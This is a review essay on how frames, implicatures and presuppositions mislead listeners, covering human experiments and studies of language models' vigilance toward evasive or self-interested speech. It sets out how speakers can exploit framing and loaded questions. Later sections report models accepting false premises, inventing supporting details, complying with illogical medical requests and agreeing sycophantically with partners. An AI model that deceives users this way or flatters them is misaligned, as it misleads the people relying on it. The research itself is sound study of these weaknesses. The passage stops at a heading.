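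In 2003, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested how speakers choose a description and what others infer from it, using a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line. If the cup had been empty beforehand, 88 per cent of speakers called it "half full", according to the blog Joyful Public Speaking (2018). They tended to call it "half empty" if it had been full. Other participants only read a description, and those who read "half empty" were more likely to infer that the cup had been full. "Half empty" was the stronger clue of the two because people normally describe containers by how full they are.

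Sher and McKenzie then tested people who didn't know what the experiment was about. Each participant had a full cup and an empty one. The researchers asked them to pour half the water from the full cup into the empty one, then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" in a particular place. Participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full.

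In another experiment, participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted some of the dice, so unexpected results were common. When black came up three times, 83 per cent of those with the mostly white die reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36 per cent of those with the mostly black die. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

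These figures show how much a frame can reveal. Suppose a listener thinks the die is equally likely to be mostly white or mostly black, and hears that black came up three times out of six. With unweighted dice, that result is equally likely either way, so the only clue is the speaker's choice to mention black:

$$P(\text{mostly white} \mid \text{“black”}) = \frac{0.83}{0.83 + 0.36} \approx 0.70$$

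If the speaker says instead that white came up three times, the probability falls to about 0.21. A literal listener's estimate stays at 0.5 in both cases.

### How a speaker can exploit the pattern

A speaker who wants people to think that a mostly black die is mostly white can report the black rolls every time. A listener who expects ordinary speakers will then be 70 per cent sure that the die is mostly white. A listener who knows that half of all speakers do this should be only 57 per cent sure.

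The same trick works with more important facts. In one of McKenzie and Nelson's scenarios, some people read that a new treatment had a 50 per cent survival rate, and others read that it had a 50 per cent mortality rate. Those who read the survival rate were more likely to infer that the old treatment had saved fewer patients. So if a company's new drug saves 50 per cent of patients and the old one saved 60 per cent, the company could advertise the survival rate and let customers conclude that the new drug is better.

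Frames can also suggest what the speaker thinks. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe a research team to a manager. All participants were given the same success rate, but some had read that the team was outstanding and others that it was incompetent. Those who had read that it was outstanding were more likely to report the number of successes rather than the number of failures. A speaker who reports a bad team's successes therefore appears to recommend it.

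McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, describe an experiment that tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. One group read that a basketball player had "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and rated him as more valuable in the "made" version. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates. A third group saw the player's record with both made and missed shots, so they saw no framing, along with one of the second group's estimates. They too rated him more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made".

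In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player, but the usual effect for a medical treatment. They presumably didn't need to infer how well a typical player shoots. Similarly, a patient who knows the old drug's survival rate is harder to mislead about the new one.

Although this inference resembles the one from "some" to "not all", the basic RSA model can't produce it. The speaker in that model prefers words that give a literal listener more information, and "half full" and "half empty" give the same amount. The speaker therefore has no reason to prefer either, and the pragmatic listener learns nothing from the choice. The inference from a frame depends instead on people's habit of mentioning whatever stands out to them. Honest speakers may not notice that they are giving this information away, which is why Sher and McKenzie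 call it leakage.

### The disease problem

The best-known framing effect is harder to explain this way. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes to combat it. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were the same in both versions, but 72 per cent chose the certain option when it was described as saving lives, and 22 per cent when it was described as deaths.

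David Mandel (2014) proposed that people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The certain option might then save more than 200 people. If people likewise hear "400 people will die" as "at least 400", more than 400 might die under the certain option. The two versions would then describe different facts, so people could reasonably choose differently.

Mandel asked 147 people how they read the numbers in a similar problem about a war zone. Of these, 64 per cent read them as "at least" and 30 per cent as "exactly". He found the usual framing effect only among people who read the numbers as "at least". When he added the word "exactly" to the options in another experiment, 59 per cent of people chose the certain option in the version about saving lives and 43 per cent in the version about deaths, compared with 58 and 26 per cent with the original wording.

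But the difference between those two results was not statistically significant. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group instead of 38, and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". Their colleague had also used "exactly" in his classes. Among 250 students over two years, 63 per cent chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25 per cent when it was described as letting 400 die. The "at least" reading may contribute to the effect for some people, but it can't be the main cause.

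Mandel's explanation also differs from information leakage in the role it gives to pragmatic inference. On the traditional analysis of number words, "200" literally means at least 200, and listeners reach "exactly 200" by implicature. If that is right, the people who show the framing effect are those who read the number more literally, as "at least 200". The roommate who hears Molly say "I ate three" makes the opposite mistake by taking "three" to mean exactly three.

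Information leakage could still play a part. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie showed people both programmes with their full consequences, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81 per cent described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. A listener could therefore reasonably take "200 people will be saved" as a recommendation.

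The difficulty is that most of these speakers described the gamble as a chance of saving people and a chance of people dying, whereas the original problem uses the same frame for both options. It is unclear why describing both options in terms of lives saved would amount to recommending one over the other, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that it does. But people can use the frame without knowing why it works. Sher and McKenzie's participants were more likely to describe both programmes in terms of lives saved when told to persuade someone to choose the certain option than when told to argue for the gamble.

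### Inference or feeling?

The main rival explanation is that frames work through emotion or attention. "75% lean" brings pleasant things to mind and "25% fat" unpleasant ones, and this affects how people judge the beef without any reasoning about the speaker. When nobody chose the frame, listeners can't infer anything about a speaker from it, so the framing effect should disappear if it depends on that inference. If the effect comes from emotion or attention, it should remain, because "lean" still sounds better than "fat".

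Leong (2020) tested this with 439 students who imagined recruiting for a basketball team. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen whether to report shots made or shots missed, and others read that a computer had chosen at random. The framing effect was about the same in both groups. In two further experiments, a friend described a packet of beef as either "85% lean" or "15% fat". In some versions, the label was torn so that the friend could read only that description. This made no detectable difference to the framing effect.

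These results favour the emotional explanation. Leong suggests that listeners make the inference too automatically for such knowledge to stop it, just as a smile may still seem happy to someone who knows a nerve disorder causes it. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an automatic inference and an emotional reaction would then produce the same result.

In Leong's last experiment, 73 pairs of students played a guessing game for points. The speaker saw two cups of water and chose whether to describe one of them, the target, by how full or how empty it was. The listener then guessed whether the target was fuller or emptier than the other cup. For the first 16 rounds, both players earned a point if the listener was right. For the next 16, the speaker earned a point only if the listener was wrong.

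| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker uses "full" when the target is the fuller cup | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker uses "full" when the target is the emptier cup | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guesses "fuller" after hearing "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guesses "fuller" after hearing "empty" | 33% | 50% |
| Listener is right | 78% | 54% |

Once speakers' and listeners' interests were opposed, speakers' choices no longer depended on the cups, and listeners stopped relying on those choices. This is close to what game theory predicts for Ann and Ben with their hidden coin.

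The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of framing. Listeners were guessing a fact about the cups, not judging how good something was, so pleasant associations had little chance to affect their answers. They may also have been matching words, since "full" sounds like "fuller". Leong had 49 other pairs with shared interests complete a sentence about the hidden cup instead, and these pairs were as likely to settle on the opposite code as on the usual one.

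Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 people on frames such as a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of losing. The framing effect weakened consistently when the speaker was a competitor, but only occasionally when the speaker had limited freedom to choose the frame. A purely emotional reaction to the words shouldn't depend on who says them, so at least part of the effect seems to involve the speaker's motives. People also seem to notice that a speaker is a rival more readily than they notice that nobody chose the frame.

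Some frames contain no pleasant or unpleasant words. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" describes the two as equal but makes boys the standard. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 597 people read a report containing three sentences of this kind, with girls and boys in one order or the other. They asked participants who was naturally more skilled at maths and which part of the report had most influenced their answer.

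| | Said "boys" after "girls are as good as boys" | Said "boys" after "boys are as good as girls" |
|---|---|---|
| Did not mention the comparison as an influence | 77% | 35% |
| Mentioned the comparison | 51% | 29% |

The researchers then measured how well participants understood what such sentences imply. Participants read about journalists who believed a stereotype but had to report truthfully that two groups had performed equally well. They were asked which sentence the journalist would write, or which group the journalist secretly thought was better. People whose answers about maths had followed the frame gave the expected answer 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the others. The link remained after the researchers controlled for other social and reasoning skills.

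This is some of the most direct evidence that skill at drawing implicatures can make a listener easier to mislead, but it is correlational, and the frame did not always sway skilled listeners. Those who mentioned the comparison were just as good at spotting the implication as those who didn't, but the frame influenced them less. When the report compared children from Montana and Wyoming, where there was no stereotype to resist, Holmes and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups of listeners.

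### Taking things for granted

A speaker can also mislead by treating something false as already settled. The question "When did you stop smoking?" assumes that the listener used to smoke. Linguists call this assumption a presupposition. "Sam has stopped smoking", "Sam hasn't stopped smoking" and "Has Sam stopped smoking?" all presuppose that Sam used to smoke, because they all use the word "stop". Words such as "the", "again" and "realise" also introduce presuppositions.

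Listeners often learn something new from a presupposition. If a colleague says that she has to collect her sister from the airport, people who didn't know she had a sister accept that she has one. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). When a remark requires an assumption that isn't yet in place, listeners normally adopt the assumption unless somebody objects. Lewis contrasted this with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls, but if he walks after three, the count doesn't change to make his move correct.

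Accommodation is usually sensible, because a cooperative speaker takes for granted only what listeners will accept without argument. A manipulative speaker can instead presuppose what is in doubt. The housemate who has emptied the shampoo bottle might ask, "Will you need the rest of your shampoo tonight?" He has asserted nothing, since a question is neither true nor false, but the owner will assume that some is left.

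Such an assumption is awkward to challenge. If the owner answers "no", it still stands. To question it, the owner has to leave the housemate's question unanswered and say something like "Wait, is there any left?", which interrupts the conversation and may sound suspicious. Listeners also concentrate on answering and may not notice the assumption behind the question. When the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, about half answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Researchers now also ask language models questions with false presuppositions.

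### Leading questions

In the 1970s, Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues studied how such questions affect witnesses. In an experiment she ran with John Palmer, 45 students watched films of car accidents and estimated the cars' speed. Those asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other said about 41 miles per hour on average, while those who read "contacted" instead said about 32. In a second experiment with 150 students, the researchers asked a week later whether there had been any broken glass. There had been none, but 32 per cent of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14 per cent of the "hit" group and 12 per cent of those who had not estimated the speed.

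"Smashed" and "contacted" differ in meaning, so these results don't isolate presupposition. Loftus and Guido Zanni came closer by changing only the article. They asked 100 students either "Did you see *a* broken headlight?" or "Did you see *the* broken headlight?" When the film hadn't shown the item, 15 per cent of answers to "the" questions were yes, compared with 7 per cent for "a".

Loftus (1975) also compared presupposing an object with merely mentioning it. Some students answered a direct question about an object that wasn't in the film they had watched, such as "Did you see a barn?" Others answered a question that presupposed the object, such as one about a station wagon parked in front of the barn. Both kinds of question made students more likely to say a week later that they had seen the object. About 29 per cent said so after the presupposing questions and 16 per cent after the direct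 ones, compared with 8 per cent of students who had received neither. Loftus did not tell any group outright that there was a barn, so the experiment doesn't show that people challenge presuppositions less than assertions.

Loftus thought false information could change the memory itself, which Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza disputed in 1985. Their participants saw slides of a burglar with a hammer, for example, and some then read an account that mentioned a screwdriver. On Loftus's usual test, which asked people to choose between the two tools, 37 per cent of the misled group were right, compared with 72 per cent of the others. But when the choice was between a hammer and a wrench, the figures were 72 and 75 per cent. Many misled participants may have forgotten the tool, or never noticed it, and trusted the account.

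Trust seems to matter. David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw found in 1980 that misleading presuppositions about an accident largely lost their effect when participants thought they came from a lawyer for one of the drivers. Vicki Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth found in 1987 that misleading questions about a bank robbery led to more errors only when the questioner seemed to know about the crime. These two grounds for doubt, the speaker's motive and knowledge, also apply to the housemate who says "some".

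### Where the mechanisms differ

Implicatures, frames and presuppositions all mislead listeners who assume that a speaker had an honest reason for choosing certain words, and distrust can weaken the effect of each. But a literal listener is safe only from implicatures and frames, because "some" doesn't rule out "all", and "half full" and "half empty" rule out the same possibilities. "The rest of your shampoo" presupposes that there is some left, and this is part of the phrase's ordinary meaning, so a literal listener still has to assume it.

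Implicature, presupposition and framing also differ in how a manipulative speaker can use them. If the housemate stated that he had put the rest of the shampoo back when the bottle was empty, his sentence would not be true. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be false or neither true nor false, but a speaker who wants to say only true things has to avoid it and put the presupposition in a question or a request instead. The housemate would also struggle to explain himself afterwards, unless he claimed that he hadn't known the bottle was empty. He can add "in fact, I used all of it" after "I used some", but he can't sensibly ask about the rest of the shampoo and add that there isn't any. A frame is the easiest of the three to defend, because the speaker can point out that the other description would have meant the same thing.

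## Do language models recognise evasive and self-interested speech?

To handle Bronston's answer about his company's account, a language model must infer that he is implying he never had a personal account, identify that this claim helps him, and discount it for that reason. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. The implicature can't mislead a model that reads the answer literally, even if it accepts everything witnesses say. A model that treats all testimony as unreliable may be just as hard to mislead, even if it can't infer what he implied.

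### Drawing the implicature

By 2025 some leading models came close to people on selected tests of implicature, according to *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), but smaller or openly available models often read sentences literally or relied on shallow cues. Models still lag behind people on harder tests. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 short passages, each with an implied claim. In one, Bo offers to help and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." The models had to judge whether the implied claim, here that Cai needs Bo to buy drinks, was true.

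The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at interpreting "some" and at recognising implied causes in newspaper articles. But models scored close to chance on remarks from real conversations.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model understood the remark. In many cases, models still picked the implied claim when the researchers hid the context or the remark itself, presumably because that claim was the more plausible option. If a model bases its belief on plausibility and not on the speaker's words, careful wording can do little to shape that belief.

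The models also had trouble when a speaker took back an implicature, as when Aya adds that Cai must have found someone by now. The gap between models and people was largest in natural conversations, and even strong models such as Qwen 3 32B Thinking did worse than people when the speaker explicitly denied the implied claim. A listener with this weakness may keep believing a misleading implicature after someone has corrected it.

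Results for "some" should be interpreted with particular care. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a test with only "some" and "all" may overestimate a model's competence, because people draw such inferences much more readily from some word scales than from others. A model's answer can also change with how much it reasons first. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often choose how much of this "thinking" the models do.

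Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested whether 40 open and seven closed models draw implicatures, changing only the amount of thinking. They told a model, for example, that a speaker had said "Some boys play", and asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believed not all boys play. They also tested "or", which usually implicates "not both". With more thinking, 30 of the 40 open models read "some", "or" or both significantly more literally. Four models moved the other way. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often four of the 47 models drew the implicature.

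| Model | Change for "some" | Change for "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 (not significant) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a less clear exception than it looks, because it too became somewhat more literal with more thinking when the researchers offered three options instead of a yes-or-no question. DeepSeek-V4 inferred "not all" more often with thinking on, by 9 points in its Pro version and 17 in its Flash version.

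Kou and colleagues also cut the models' reasoning short to see when their interpretation changed. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B drew "not all" 37 points more often after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 22 points less often after 1,024. The models tended to reach the everyday interpretation early and replace it with the literal one as they reasoned further.

With thinking on, the models' accuracy on inferences that depend on context mostly held steady or improved. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one set of indirect answers rose by 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models that took this test did significantly worse. More thinking may therefore keep a model from being misled by the housemate's "some", but not by a reply like Bronston's, which misleads because listeners hear it as an indirect "no". This protection is not vigilance, because Kou and colleagues gave the models no reason to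 distrust the speaker. A model that reads "some" literally here will also miss what honest speakers mean by it.

The wording of the test also affects the results. In *Neither True nor False* (2026), models labelled sentences as true, false or neither. Given no examples or special instructions, they accepted every sentence in which "some" was literally true, whatever it implied. With other prompts, the rate of answers reflecting the implicature never exceeded 15 per cent. A model that treats a question as a logic exercise can appear unaffected by an implicature that would mislead it in conversation.

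### Seeing whom an answer serves

Courtrooms are a good place to test whether models can identify whom an answer helps, because the two sides want opposite outcomes. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) uses 3,325 questions and answers from cross-examinations in three American cases. Of these, 2,025 come from the O. J. Simpson trial of 1995, 1,226 from the West Memphis Three murder trials of 1994, and 74 from the 2006 trial of two Enron executives.

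Three annotators, a journalist and two linguistics students, labelled about 800 turns from a juror's point of view. They decided whether each reply helped the witness, hurt the witness, was neutral or gave no answer, and they considered what the witness implied as well as what the witness said. The instructions included an example based on Bronston's reply, in which a witness is asked about a Swiss bank account and says that his company has one. This reply counts as helping the witness because it implies that he has none himself.

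The annotators also judged whether each answer was relevant, clear and consistent with earlier testimony, and whether it seemed honest. Zheng and colleagues used these labels to calculate a benefit and a penalty for each turn, adapting the Jury's score in message exchange games. Let $v$ be the answer's total fault score, with 0.4 for irrelevance, 0.4 for lack of clarity and 0.2 for apparent dishonesty.

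| Effect of the answer's content | Benefit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the witness | 1 | $v$ |
| Neutral | 0.5 | $0.5v$ |
| No answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hurts the witness | $v$ | 1 |

A witness who contradicts earlier testimony also loses a fifth of all the benefits collected so far. Under this scheme, evasion reduces the benefit of a helpful answer, because it makes the answer less credible, but it also reduces the damage from a harmful one. Zheng and colleagues accept that the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

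In their opening example, a lawyer asks a flight attendant whether she ever falsified a report about in-flight safety. She replies that, to her knowledge, a colleague once corrected one, implying that she herself falsified nothing. "Corrected" makes the colleague's action sound harmless, and "to my knowledge" lets her plead ignorance later. A trusting listener takes the implied denial as sincere, while a vigilant listener recognises the denial but also sees that it serves her and that she could take it back.

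Suppose the annotators judge that her answer helps her but is irrelevant and unclear, so that $v$ is 0.8. She then receives a benefit of 1 and a penalty of 0.8, which is a small net gain. If they judge instead that the answer hurts her, the benefit is 0.8 and the penalty is 1, which is a small net loss.

GPT-4o made that second judgement when Zheng and colleagues asked whether the reply was cooperative and whether it increased her risk of losing. It called the reply evasive and potentially damaging, and wrote that the mention of a colleague raised wider doubts about safety reports and that jurors might think she was hiding something. Zheng and colleagues count this as a mistake because her implied denial helps her against the charge.

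But GPT-4o's prediction about the jurors could be right. Chief Justice Burger thought that Bronston's irrelevant answer should have alerted the lawyer, and a jury could react in the same way. The question about her risk of losing may also have invited a negative answer. The clearer failure is that GPT-4o never mentioned the denial she wanted the jurors to infer, although it noted that she had avoided the question about her own actions.

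Zheng and colleagues then gave 12 model versions the same task as the annotators. Half were ordinary models and half were their reasoning counterparts, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off and on, and several versions of Qwen and Llama. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judgement | Agreement among annotators | Models' average agreement with annotators |
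|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer helps or hurts | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Benefit | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Running balance of benefits and penalties | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Apparent honesty | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models were much better at judging how a witness answered than at judging whom the answer helped. But their high scores for relevance and honesty are less impressive than they look, because most answers were relevant and honest, and a model could agree with the annotators by rarely finding a fault.

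Larger models agreed with the annotators more than smaller ones did, by 0.16 on benefits and 0.10 on whether an answer helped or hurt. Instructions on how to read strategic answers, or a few worked examples, made little difference. The best results were much closer than the average to the level of agreement among the annotators themselves. On whether an answer helped or hurt, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on reached 0.41 for testimony by defence witnesses in the West Memphis trials, compared with 0.59 among the annotators. It scored only 0.11 on the Enron testimony.

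The benefit and penalty scores together predicted 75 per cent of the annotators' judgements about which side had won a turn, which is some evidence that the scores measure something real. But the same person supplied both the labels and the verdict, so part of this result may reflect annotators being consistent with themselves. Annotators often disagreed about who had won (0.29), and their verdicts were harder to predict when they said emotion had influenced them.

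This test measures whether models see whom an answer serves, so low scores don't necessarily mean that a model missed an implicature. Many answers under cross-examination have no hidden meaning. When a lawyer asks a witness whether he is taking medication, a plain yes may hurt him because it invites doubts about his state of mind. To see this, a model has to understand what each side is trying to prove. When a model fails on an evasive answer, the test can't show whether it missed the implied claim or the claim's effect.

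### Discounting self-interested advice

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models trust a speaker less when the speaker has something to gain. In their first experiment, two players see images of blue and yellow circles and guess how many more blue circles there are than yellow. The second player's images are harder but have the same answers. After guessing, the second player learns either a number the first player gives as advice or the first player's actual answer, secretly observed.

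GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards a secretly observed answer than towards advice, and further when the players shared a reward than when they competed. People show the same pattern, but the difference between observed answers and advice is small. On average, people moved 37 per cent of the way towards an observed answer and 34 per cent towards advice. Because the prompt stated that advice need not be honest, the experiment shows that the models can use a warning but does not show whether they would have recognised the danger without one.

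When the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60 per cent of the way in three of the four comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning made them too trusting. But the models' first guesses were wrong more than half the time and the other player had an easier image, so a large move may have been sensible.

The second experiment reused the recommendations that Oktar and colleagues had given to people, with the same 16 combinations of speaker and incentive. The models rated the product, how much each speaker cared about the listener, and how attractive each incentive was.

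Wu and colleagues compared the language models' product ratings with people's ratings and with a rational model by Oktar and colleagues, fitted to each language model's own ratings of speakers and incentives. A high correlation with the rational model means that a language model's trust follows from its own view of the speaker.

| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
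|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (small) | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (small) | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| Gemma 3-4B (small) | 0.288 | 0.266 |

The four large models without built-in reasoning came very close to the human pattern, but a correlation doesn't show how much they discounted advice. If people's ratings rose from 20 to 80 as a speaker became more trustworthy, a gullible model whose ratings rose proportionally from 78 to 80 would still correlate perfectly with them.

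DeepSeek-R1's low average combines very different results from two versions of the prompt. When the prompt presented the choice as the model's own, DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.793. When a user described the same choice and asked for its opinion, the correlation was −0.141, so its trust did not depend sensibly on who the speaker was or what the speaker stood to gain. This is a serious weakness in an assistant, because assistants normally advise users on the users' own choices.

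For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product, how much the YouTuber gained from the deal and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. The table gives the range of correlations with the rational model across four versions of the prompt. In the right-hand column, the prompt also included an instruction to consider the YouTuber's intentions and incentives.

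| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that stresses motives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.006 to 0.121 | 0.137 to 0.312 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.033 to 0.190 | 0.200 to 0.283 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.011 to 0.098 | 0.029 to 0.152 |

The reminder raised the correlation in all 12 comparisons, significantly in eight. But even at a correlation of 0.312, the rational model explains only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Wu and colleagues think that other details in the transcripts distract the language models, and report that the rational model fitted short transcripts better than long ones. This comparison is shaky because six of its 24 correlations are zero to 14 decimal places. Real ratings would almost never produce that, so something may have gone wrong with the fitting.

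The fall from above 0.7 to below 0.2 also overstates the loss of vigilance. The speakers in the second experiment ranged from a partner with nothing to gain to a stranger earning $1,000, whereas nearly all the YouTubers in the third were strangers paid by a sponsor. Because the YouTubers' motives differed so little, even a perfectly vigilant reader would base most of the rating on what the advert revealed about the product, which the rational model ignores. No people rated the adverts, so it isn't known whether they would have done better.

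Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Skepticism* that a special prompt makes models highly vigilant towards teachers. Their results are not reliable evidence, because their figures for ten existing models are identical to those of Wu and colleagues, even though the two papers describe different tasks.

Wu and colleagues tested trust in open recommendations, so a model could do well in any of their experiments without drawing implicatures. The same is true of *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), which tests whether AI agents give way when users press them with claims the agents can't check, such as a claim to expertise. A test of both implicature and trust would give a model a true but misleading remark, vary the speaker's motive, and ask separately what the speaker meant and whether that was true, as Pouscoulous and Dulcinati did with people.

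### Does more reasoning make models worse at this?

Kou et al., Zheng et al. and Wu et al. all report cases in which reasoning models did worse. The evidence is strongest for the literal reading of "some" and "or", because Kou et al. tested each model with different amounts of thinking and changed nothing else.

To test the effect of reasoning, Zheng and colleagues mostly compared pairs of models that also differed in training. Reasoning lowered agreement with the annotators on penalties by 0.10 and slightly improved judgements of clarity. It had no statistically significant effect on judgements of benefits, the running balance or whether an answer helped or hurt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lets users switch thinking on or off, was slightly better with thinking on at identifying whom an answer helped in the West Memphis testimony (0.41 against 0.38).

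Wu and colleagues compared models from different families and limited the reasoning models to 750 tokens of output, which may have cut some of them off before they finished. Asking the ordinary models in the same experiment to reason step by step made no significant difference. This suggests that the token limit, or something about the reasoning models other than step-by-step reasoning, lowered their scores.

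The models' written reasoning suggests one possible explanation. In the West Memphis trials, a prosecutor asked an expert on police coercion how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He replied that in one case a court had rejected a line of testimony that depended on his. One reasoning model's response first said that this admission might hurt him. It then described the reply as an attempt to limit the damage, reversed its conclusion several times and ended by saying that the answer helped him, confusing an attempt to soften bad news with good news. Zheng and colleagues warn that such text may not reveal how a model reaches its answer. But Kou and colleagues found a similar pattern by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking the answer each time, which is better evidence that the conclusion changes along the way.

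These findings may not carry over to newer models. Wu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and larger models did better in both studies, so more capable successors may do better still. But most leading models now reason before they answer. Even for "some", the direction of the effect differed among the newer models that Kou and colleagues tested, for example between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

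Kou and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, which was to take the model's answer after the first 128 tokens of reasoning. Two small models then recovered the everyday reading of "some" without getting worse at questions that called for a literal reading. A model changed in this way would interpret honest speakers better, but the housemate could also mislead it more easily unless it took his motives into account.

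## Do language models act on misleading premises, framing and advice?

A language model may accept a claim it has the knowledge to reject, or follow advice it can recognize as bad. Several experiments therefore compare what a model can work out when asked directly with what it does when nobody asks.

### False premises in questions

Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, asked three models 1,104 German questions that presuppose made-up events, three times each. For example, asking whether the audience applauded after Lars Klingbeil's speech at the CDU conference assumes that he gave one. Klingbeil was a leader of the rival SPD, Germany's main centre-left party. Some of the made-up events were ordinary, like the speech, and others were odd, like a magic show. Annotators judged whether each answer rejected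 the false premise.

| Model | Rejected the premise | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

(The text of the paper puts Llama's rejection rate at 50 per cent, but the three shares could not then add up to 100.)

Llama sometimes invented details to fit the premise. One question was whether the far-right AfD resented that its leader had held a language course at the CDU conference. Llama answered yes and added that some members had criticised the course as cooperation with a party they reject.

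Whether Llama rejected a premise depended most on whether the question was plain, negated or softened by a word such as "possibly", though the effect was small. All the premises were false, so a model that objected to every question would have scored perfectly. The results also don't show whether the models that accepted a premise had learned the facts that contradicted it.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested the same three models on party policies to separate ignorance from reluctance to object. They used the positions that four German parties had declared on 38 issues before the 2024 European elections. They asked the models directly whether a party held a position, and also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters resented the fact that the AfD was *not* in favour of permanent border controls, which the party actually supports.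 Admitting to not knowing counted as rejecting the false premise, so a model could do well without knowing the party's policy. The models still had considerable difficulty rejecting false premises. Llama answered the AfD question by saying that many voters were angry about the party's supposed position.

Models also fail to object in medicine, where the consequences can be worse. *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, a summary by the American hospital group Mass General Brigham of research it led, reports that models such as GPT-4 complied with illogical requests that would produce false medical information, although they had the information needed to challenge them.

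In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) offer a pragmatic explanation for why models don't challenge harmful beliefs. On this account, a model accepts a user's false premise so that the conversation can go on, much as the shampoo's owner accepts "the rest of your shampoo". Lachenmaier and her colleagues consider the related possibility that models imitate how people avoid contradicting each other to spare embarrassment.

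Models can accept a claim even when they have evidence against it. In *Sycophancy Undermines Epistemic Vigilance in Cooperative Vision-Language Tasks*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave two models one image each and had them work out through conversation whether the images were the same. The models often overlooked important details in their own image and agreed with their partner instead. The researchers reduced these errors by adjusting the models' internal activity to make them less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree uncritically. They derived the adjustment from examples unrelated to the task, which suggests that a general tendency to agree causes some of the errors.

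This seems to be more common in some tasks than others. In *MT-PingEval* (2026), where models with different private information also had to cooperate, an AI judge found little sycophancy overall. The sycophancy it did find was usually the endorsement of a false or unsupported premise. The partners in both experiments shared a goal, so a model that gives way to them would be at least as vulnerable to a partner trying to make it fail.

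### Slanted reports and product descriptions

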